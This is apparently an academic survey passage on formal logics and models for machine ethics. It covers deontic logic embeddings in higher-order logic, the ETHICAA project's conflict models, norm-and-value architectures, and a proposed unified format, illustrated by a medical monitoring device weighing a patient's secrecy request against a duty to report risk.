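Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) explain in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that axiom K and necessitation now follow from the definition. If *p* → *q* and *p* both hold in every acceptable world, so does *q*. Axiom D follows once the designer states that every world has at least one acceptable world.

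To add knowledge, the designer introduces a second relation, which gives a fusion of the two logics. Bridge principles become conditions on the relations. For example, "ought implies can" holds for every *p* if and only if, from each world, at least one acceptable world is also possible. If no acceptable world were possible from some world, we could let *p* be true in exactly the acceptable worlds, and *p* would be obligatory but impossible at that world.

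Benzmüller and colleagues work out Åqvist's system E, an object logic for conditional obligations, in full. In E, O(*q* | *p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds, and a world is best if it is at least as good as every other such world. Their encoding of E in HOL takes about 30 lines. They also prove that the encoding is *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in E if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. Without such a proof, the software might be testing a slightly different logic.

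Many researchers in knowledge representation distrust HOL because it is undecidable. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that stating an easy problem in HOL does not make it hard. A decidable modal formula translates into a decidable part of HOL, and the provers pass such problems to specialised solvers. This is a good answer for easy problems, but the model finder Nitpick was no use when a student encoded T-STIT, Lorini's logic of action, time and groups. T-STIT requires infinite models, and Nitpick searches only finite ones.

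### Testing laws and moral theories

One test concerns the GDPR. Companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they process it unlawfully, they must erase it. A contract also obliges a company to keep the data if the processing was lawful. The company has unlawfully processed the data of a customer, Peter. In standard deontic logic, the prover derived a contradiction from this within milliseconds. It also derived duties to erase Peter's data, to keep it and to kill a woman named Mary. In system E, Nitpick found a model in which all the rules and facts are true, and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

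E is less suited to conflicts. In the monitoring case, O(*t* | *r*) and O(¬*t* | *s*) can both be true, since the best worlds with a risk may be worlds where nobody has asked for secrecy. But here the patient is at risk and has also asked for secrecy, and the two rules do not determine what is obligatory, so the modeller has to rank telling against silence in such worlds. If telling is better, it is obligatory. If the two are level, neither is obligatory. If the modeller treats them as incomparable, no world is best, and everything becomes obligatory given *r* and *s*, including deleting the patient's records.

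E also has an axiom, □*q* → O(*q* | *p*), that makes whatever is settled obligatory. Horty's account of obligation had the same defect.

In a more ambitious test, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must grant the same right to every other agent. To encode the argument, they used a product construction to combine a logic of conditional obligation with David Kaplan's logic of context-dependent words such as "I". The provers helped them find and fix minor gaps, and Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. The step from "my freedom and well-being are a necessary good for me" to "given this, I ought to pursue them" relies on an axiom that connects goodness with obligation. A critic of Gewirth can accept that the proof is valid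 but reject this axiom.

Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, turned to disputes over who owns a wild animal. In the best-known such case, *Pierson v. Post* (1805), one man was chasing a fox when another killed it and took it. Lomfeld, a legal philosopher, sets freedom against security and utility against equality, and divides these four basic values into eight principles:

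- *Freedom:* will and responsibility.
- *Security:* stability and reliance.
- *Utility:* efficiency and gain.
- *Equality:* fairness and equity.

A legal rule then becomes a conditional preference between values. For example, health security outweighs freedom of movement if there is a pandemic and a voluntary shutdown has failed. A hospital could likewise say that security outweighs freedom if a patient is in danger and too confused to judge the danger. These preferences need no numerical weights. Using a modal logic of preferences as the object logic, the software reconstructed well-known rulings and generated justifications for them in terms of values. It checked that each ruling followed from the preferences and background knowledge the modellers had entered, but it could not check whether those preferences were right.

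*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) applies the method to reasoning by language models. It treats the logic as a module that researchers can swap while keeping the same provers.

### A common language without a common theory

At a 2023 seminar, Benzmüller himself asked whether HOL, the host logic, is enough for flexible normative reasoning or whether LogiKEy cannot handle some logics (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, *Normative Reasoning for AI*). Modal logics fit well in HOL. Input/output logic is more awkward because its norms have no truth values, and by 2019 researchers had only begun experimenting with its two simplest versions. The seminar report describes the encoding of abstract argumentation as partly done.

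How the host represents sentences also affects which logics it can embed. If an embedding treats a sentence as just a property of worlds, the host cannot distinguish two sentences that are true in the same worlds, such as *t* and *t* ∧ (*t* ∨ *q*). Goble's BDL avoids deontic explosion by treating such sentences differently. A *deep* embedding can distinguish them because it stores each formula as syntax and defines its truth separately. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) reports that researchers can develop both kinds of embedding side by side and have a computer prove that they agree. So far this has been done for propositional and first-order modal logic.

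A host that could express every formalism would give them a common language but would not unify them into one theory. Suppose one file ranks the report rule above the secrecy rule and another reverses the order. The software can confirm that each file is consistent, but it cannot determine which one the hospital should install. The host also does not determine how the concepts of different logics correspond. In system E, "ought" is about the best worlds, in Horty's STIT logic it is about choices that no other choice dominates, and in input/output logic it is about what a set of norms yields. We can define all three in HOL, and a prover can test a proposed link between them, such as the claim that whatever an agent ought to see to also ought to be the case. But somebody has to propose the link and decide whether a counterexample refutes it or reveals a fault in one of the definitions.

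Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto reply that this openness is intended. They distinguish a foundation, which commits its users to one logic, from a methodology, which lets them study and replace that logic. They worry that users forget the assumptions in a foundation. Some mathematical libraries, for instance, define 1/0 as 0 to simplify proofs, and later users may mistake the convention for a mathematical truth. As a practical success, they cite Kirchner's encoding of the philosopher Edward Zalta's theory of abstract objects in HOL, which exposed a known paradox that had re-entered the theory unnoticed.

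Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto say they chose classical HOL as the host for every logic in their system because of its expressiveness and its software, and that another host could replace it. This is their answer to the possible objection that such a system is not very pluralist. They add that encoding a theory requires making hidden choices explicit, such as whether "everyone" covers all possible individuals or only those who exist in the world in question. For a hospital, this choice could determine whether a duty to protect every patient extends to people who may never be born.

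This defence is convincing for research, where the aim is to compare theories, but a hospital has to install one theory in its devices. It could use the host to run its policy under several logics before choosing. If every logic yields a duty to report in some situation, the choice of logic makes no difference in that situation. If the verdicts differ, as those of standard deontic logic and system E do in Mary's case, people can examine the case and decide which verdict they are prepared to defend.

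## What a unified representation would have to contain

A host logic lets a hospital state its policy in many different logics, but someone still has to decide what the policy must mention. In 2015 Belloni and colleagues wanted one framework for representing, detecting and managing ethical conflicts, but two years later ETHICAA had four separate models.

### Four models from one project

Boissier and colleagues' 2017 report compared the four models and concluded that none was sufficient alone. Earlier sections described three of them, the Petri nets, the judgement process and the argument graphs. The fourth specifies an agent as a tree that divides its goals into subgoals. According to *Éthique et agents autonomes*, the ETHICAA project's white paper, software turns the moral rules behind an ethical principle into a property that must always hold, and a theorem prover checks that the agent's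 behaviour preserves it. An agent can pass this check even if it sometimes breaks one of the moral rules.

| Model | What it represents | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal trees | Moral rules about states, with priorities that depend on the context | Rules about actions whatever their results, and credit for satisfying several rules at once |
| Petri nets | Values as resources, responsibility, authority | Moral rules and principles as separate elements |
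| Judgement process | Values, moral rules, ranked principles | Authority, and a value system |
| Argument graphs | Moral rules, norms, which values matter in a context | Principles that the agent can reason about |

Boissier and colleagues considered the judgement process the most complete, but it did not include authority or a value system, which specifies how much each value matters in a given context. In 2016, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier had already used the process to judge other agents, though not to share decisions with them. Boissier and colleagues therefore understated its scope when they wrote that only the Petri nets dealt with several agents. The next step was to define a "global abstract model" of everything involved in an ethical conflict, so that researchers could see which parts each model covers.

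*Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), the project's next report, turned to groups. It defines a *collective ethics* as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides joint actions. An organisation can write down its collective ethics, or the ethics can emerge from its members' behaviour. The report also gives a formula for the ethical image that one agent forms of another, which is the weighted share of the other agent's actions that conform to the observer's ethics. In one setting, an agent counts as ethical if this share is at least 75 per cent. An agent can then use its trust in others as a condition in its own moral rules, for example "it is immoral to be dishonest with someone I trust to be honest". The image doesn't show why an action failed to conform, which could be because the two agents disagree about the facts, about what is good or about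 what is right.

The other half of the report is about which groups agents form. It represents a value as a condition on when an agent moves to another group, and groups can be unstable even if every agent has the same value. Suppose *A* wants to work with *B*, *B* prefers to work alone, and both are altruists. When they are apart, *B* joins *A* to please *A*, and once they are together, *A* leaves to please *B*. The cycle repeats even though neither agent breaks a rule. Boissier and colleagues treated trust and group formation independently and left merging them to future work, so the general model they had called for in 2017 was still missing.

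### A unifying architecture from 2026

The most recent attempt at a general model is by Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*. They model norms as constraints and values as objectives. In each state *s*, the norms determine which actions are acceptable, and a value function *v* gives every action a number. The agent then chooses an action *a* that

maximises *v*(*s*, *a*), subject to *a* being acceptable in *s*.

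A pure consequentialist has no norms, so every action is acceptable. An agent with norms but no values may choose any action that complies. An agent with several values needs a rule for combining them. If norms come from several sources, each source has its own set of acceptable actions, and a conflict arises when no action belongs to all the sets. An override function then uses the norms, the values and the state to create exceptions that make at least one action acceptable.

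Sileno and Zurek define a *role*, such as parent or teacher, as a set of norms, a way of combining values, and an override function. They represent virtue ethics as the practical wisdom that lets one agent combine several roles. They represent contractualism, which bases morality on what people can agree to, by comparing an individual's norms and values with those of a group.

A system might need both norms and values because an observer can check compliance with a duty immediately, whereas consequences take time to appear and are uncertain. For example, a medical device's log shows at once whether the device sent a report, but it may take weeks to find out whether the report helped the patient.

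In the monitoring case, the hospital accepts only telling and the patient accepts only silence. Their sets of acceptable actions do not overlap, so there is a conflict. If the override function favours the hospital, telling becomes the only acceptable action.

Sileno and Zurek show how different ethical theories can fit into one optimisation problem. They call the formal part a sketch, and it includes no theorem, implementation or worked case. They leave for future work discourse ethics, which requires a group to hear the people a policy affects, and care ethics, which requires it to protect the vulnerable. The formal part does not represent beliefs, causes or relations of authority, and it creates no duty towards the side that loses. The exceptions in its rules show which norm the agent overrode, but an optional step that rewrites the rules without exceptions removes this record.

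Some of the definitions also need to be more precise. Suppose only explicitly permitted or obligatory actions are acceptable, and we pool the norms of the hospital and the patient. Telling and staying silent are then both obligatory, so both are acceptable, and the conflict appears only if we keep the two sources separate.

The grades for comparing individual and group norms can also depend on wording. Suppose the device can only tell or stay silent, and the hospital requires telling and forbids silence. The device's own rule could be "you must stay silent" or "you must not tell", which require the same thing here. With the first wording, the hospital's norms are "strongly unacceptable" to the device, because its rule requires something the hospital forbids. With the second, they are only "weakly unacceptable".

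*ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) provides a shared vocabulary, not a decision procedure. Its ontology has one module for ethical theory and another for context, which includes agents, roles, intentions, time, place and the severity of consequences. A morally right action upholds at least one ethical principle, and a morally wrong action violates at least one. Telling the physician does both, so these conditions alone do not determine whether it is right or wrong, and the ontology has a third class for "grey" actions. Aijaz and colleagues do not claim that the ontology is complete, and their glossary includes neither belief nor authority.

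### What each family of formalisms covers

The table shows whether each formalism from the earlier sections can represent these notions. *Direct* means the formalism's own definitions use the notion. *Encoded* means a modeller can add labels, states or rules for the notion and get at least some of the right conclusions. *No* means adding a label for it would not change any verdict. Each mark is a judgement about the version of the formalism best suited to that notion, so no single version has all the marks in its column.

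| Notion | Deontic logics | Defaults and input/output norms | STIT logics | Causal models and ethical tests | Argument graphs | Rewards | Petri nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and actions | Direct | Encoded | Direct | Direct | Encoded | Direct | Direct |
| Authority | Encoded | Encoded | No | No | Encoded | Encoded | Direct |
| Beliefs | Direct | Encoded | Direct | Direct | Encoded | Direct | Encoded |
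| Causes | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | Direct |
| Norms with conditions | Direct | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Encoded | Encoded |
| Sources of norms | Encoded | Encoded | No | No | Direct | Encoded | Encoded |
| Values | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Ethical principles | No | Encoded | No | Direct | Encoded | Encoded | No |
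| Reasons for priorities | No | Direct | No | No | Direct | No | No |
| What a defeated duty leaves owing | Encoded | Encoded | No | No | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded |

No family directly expresses all ten notions in the table, and none directly expresses what an agent still owes after one duty overrides another. Designers can combine families. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), for instance, adds prioritized default rules to a learning agent, because designs based only on rewards tend to judge actions only by their consequences. According to the table, rewards and default rules together directly express five of the ten notions.

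### Who acts, and what they know

A unified representation needs a notion if two ethically different situations would have the same representation without it, according to the test of adequacy from the first section. Each notion below comes with such a pair of situations. The format combines notions from several sources, and no single source proposes it.

Suppose either the patient or a nephew who bought the device orders it not to send today's readings to the home help. The available actions and their results are the same in both cases, but the patient has a say over personal data and the nephew does not. ETHICAA points out that home care involves many people outside the hospital, including family doctors, home helps and relatives, and asks whether a device can assist patients while respecting their right to disobey medical advice. An entry for authority therefore has to specify who holds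 it, over whom and on what subject. For example, a patient may be entitled to hide a reading from the home help but not to have the device falsify it.

The need to represent beliefs is clearest in Cignarale's hospital case. Bethany knows about an allergy that Alice is unaware of, and she knows that Alice thinks Bethany is unaware of it too. Suppose we change only Alice's belief about Bethany, so that Alice expects Bethany to mention any allergy. Alice will then take Bethany's silence to mean that there is none, so the silence misleads her, whereas in the original case it only leaves her uninformed. The format therefore needs to represent beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

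The representation would also have to include agents' practical knowledge. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) starts from the idea that a doctor ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but we should excuse a doctor who doesn't know how. An agent can also know one kind of obligation and not another. In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's example, the anaesthetist knew what she ought to do given her beliefs but not what she objectively ought to do, so only the former could guide her.

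Actions and causes matter even when the outcomes are the same. Suppose two patients are hospitalised because their physicians received no report from the patients' devices. One device withheld its report, and the other had lost its connection. In one of the trolley models by Boissier and colleagues, the value "minimise casualties" is lost whether the agent decides to do nothing, makes no decision or is somewhere else. To distinguish these cases, a description has to include what the agent did, what else it could have done and what resulted.

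A unified representation would have to include the current situation, its history, the relationships between the people involved and the time available for a decision. ETHICAA objects that models of ethics almost always reduce this context to the current situation.

### What is required, and by whom

In the 2018 report by Boissier and colleagues, Little John has a rule against stealing from the poor and Friar Tuck has a rule against stealing from anyone, so they behave alike until they meet a rich man. A unified representation therefore has to record each norm's condition as well as the behaviour it has produced so far.

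The representation must also separate an obligation's condition from its content. A duty to help a man whom Smith has robbed does not imply that Smith ought to have robbed him. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) blocks this inference by treating obligations as rules outside the logic.

The representation must record each norm's source because an agent may owe one person what it does not owe another. In an example by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, a user has assigned an agent to rescue John. The agent that combines utility with hazard avoidance makes a safe detour to rescue Sheila, and John's deadline passes. It ignores the assignment when deciding whether to detour, so it would treat John the same way if nobody had assigned it to rescue him. The dutiful agent rescues John, which fulfills its commitment, and can then collect another victim, Max. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues treat commitment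 as a separate mechanism, but a norm that records its source, start and end can also represent it.

Two actions can comply with the same norms and still differ in value. Suppose two drones survey the same wetland, obey the same airspace rules and return equally good data, but one flies low over people's gardens. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) makes this distinction with an environmental drone, for which aviation rules are hard constraints but the balance between data quality, privacy and ecological impact may legitimately vary between stakeholders.

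### How the agent decided, and what it still owes

Two care robots may both refuse to lie to a patient who needs exercise. One follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids the lie, and the other is utilitarian and expects the lie to do too little good. If the lie had a larger benefit, only the utilitarian robot would change its answer. A unified representation therefore has to record the principle each robot applies as well as its verdict.

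The same applies to priorities. A hospital might rank reporting above secrecy because patients could die, or because complete records lower its insurance premiums. Patients could reasonably accept the first reason and reject the second. The reason also affects how long the priority holds, since the threat to life may pass while the insurance incentive remains. Baldi and colleagues note that the usual ethical frameworks do not prescribe a unique resolution when their principles conflict, so somebody has to supply the priority and the reason for it. A numerical weight alone does not supply that reason. ETHICAA warns against giving one ethical framework a weight of 0.6 and another 0.2, because if the numbers have no real basis, the only justification for a decision is that it scored highest.

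Finally, suppose two devices each broke a confidence last week. One has since told its patient and apologised, while the other has done neither. They have the same rules and face no conflict today, but only the second still owes an apology. The format must therefore record unmet obligations and whether the agent has made amends.

### A definition of conflict

These components allow a definition of conflict that does not depend on where the conflict arises. Let a *requirement* be a norm in force, a minimum level for some value or a duty left over from the past, together with the agent that must meet it. Let *F* be the set of courses of action open to the agents. Then

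two or more requirements *conflict* if and only if no course of action in *F* meets all of them, but removing any one leaves requirements that some course of action does meet.

The second condition excludes irrelevant requirements and also identifies conflicts that don't exist between any two agents. Suppose the hospital wants the device to tell the physician or the nurse, the patient wants it to tell the nurse or nobody, and the physician wants it to tell the physician or nobody. Any two of them can agree on an option, but all three cannot, so a program that compared requirements only in pairs would miss the conflict.

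A conflict is a *dilemma* if the priorities defeat none of the requirements in it. If they defeat one, the agent can meet the rest, because of the second condition. The bearers and sources of the requirements determine which of ETHICAA's four places the conflict belongs to. To find the conflicts an agent believes exist, we apply the same test to the options and requirements it believes exist. This preserves Rakow and colleagues' distinction between actual and believed conflicts.

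The definition uses values only by setting a minimum level for each. If agents had to promote every value as much as possible, nearly every choice would be a conflict. Sileno and Zurek also use minimum levels, to determine whether an agent can endorse an obligation. But they call an obligation "weakly acceptable" if it reaches the minimum for just one value, so an obligation to make a report that protects the patient's health but destroys all privacy would qualify. Under the definition above, failing to reach the minimum for privacy would leave a requirement unmet.

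### The monitoring case in this format

The following version of the case adds a few details so that every component has an entry.

| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents | Device, patient, physician, hospital, manufacturer |
| Authority | The hospital may instruct the device about risks. The patient may decide who receives personal data. Nobody has settled who decides about a risk that the patient has confided. |
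| History | The patient ate sweets, told the device and asked for secrecy. The device made no promise. |
| Beliefs | The device believes that the patient is in serious danger and wants secrecy. The physician believes that the device's reports are complete. |
| Actions and effects | Sending the blood sugar reading allows treatment and breaks the confidence. Sending the whole conversation does the same and reveals more. Sending nothing leaves the danger untreated. |
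| Norms | *Hospital:* if there is a risk, report it within the hour. *Patient:* after a request for secrecy, do not report. *Manufacturer:* tell the patient about every report. |
| Values | Health, privacy, honesty |
| Principle | Among the options that meet all undefeated requirements, reject any that another option beats on one value and at least equals on the rest. |
| Priorities | Reporting defeats secrecy if the danger is serious, because the patient could die. The hospital set this priority. |
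| Unmet obligations | None so far |

The next table shows which norms each option meets.

| Option | Report the risk | Keep the secret | No hidden reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reading and tell the patient | Met | Broken | Met |
| Send the conversation and tell the patient | Met | Broken | Met |
| Send the reading without telling the patient | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Send nothing | Broken | Met | Met |

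No option both reports the risk and keeps the secret, so these two norms conflict. The manufacturer's norm is not part of the conflict, because the device can satisfy it along with either of the others. Since the danger is serious, the reporting norm overrides the secrecy norm. That leaves the two options in which the device sends a report and tells the patient. If the reading contains everything the physician needs, sending it is as good for the patient's health as sending the conversation, and better for privacy. The device therefore sends the reading and tells the patient. It then records under unmet obligations that it has broken a confidence and owes the patient an explanation and an apology.

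The manufacturer's norm excludes the secret report that ETHICAA's Petri net could not distinguish from an open one. But the modeller had to write this norm, because the format only provides a place for it.

If the danger is minor, the priority does not apply and the conflict is a dilemma. The entry for authority shows that nobody has settled who decides. The device could ask the hospital and the patient, but it has only an hour. ETHICAA suggests that an agent short of time should rule out the options that fail its highest principle, keep one of the rest as a provisional choice, and apply further principles if time allows. The device could at least rule out the hidden report immediately.

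### Which components depend on a moral theory

Boissier and colleagues, Aijaz and colleagues, and Sileno and Zurek use different vocabularies, but all represent agents, actions, rules or principles that actions can violate, and some measure of good and bad results. Some of these proposals lack beliefs and authority, but including them does not favour any moral theory, since even a utilitarian device must account for what the physician knows and whose orders people will follow.

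Other components are contested. Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist may say that a defeated duty leaves only regret, so they would leave the entry for unmet obligations empty, at least when the agent did nothing wrong. Someone who shares Dancy's doubts about general rules would object to the entry for principles. The format omits intention, but anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect would need to add it. Aijaz and colleagues treat intention as morally important whatever the consequences, while act utilitarianism ignores it when judging an act.

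The order of the steps is also contested. It suits a deontologist to exclude options by norms first and then rank the rest by values. Sileno and Zurek use the same order but acknowledge that it may exclude very valuable actions, and that people must then reconsider the norms.

Sileno and Zurek describe ethical theories as complementary parts of one architecture. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), however, argues that formal approaches modelled on deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism can contradict one another, just as those theories do, because ethics has no unified and consistent theory of what we ought to do. Both views can be correct. One format can represent norms and values separately, but they still conflict whenever the norms forbid the most valuable action.

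The definition of conflict isn't neutral either. A utilitarian hospital would enter a single requirement, to do whatever has the best results. Since a conflict needs at least two requirements, the monitoring case would not count as a conflict, and the patient's request for secrecy would appear only in the history.
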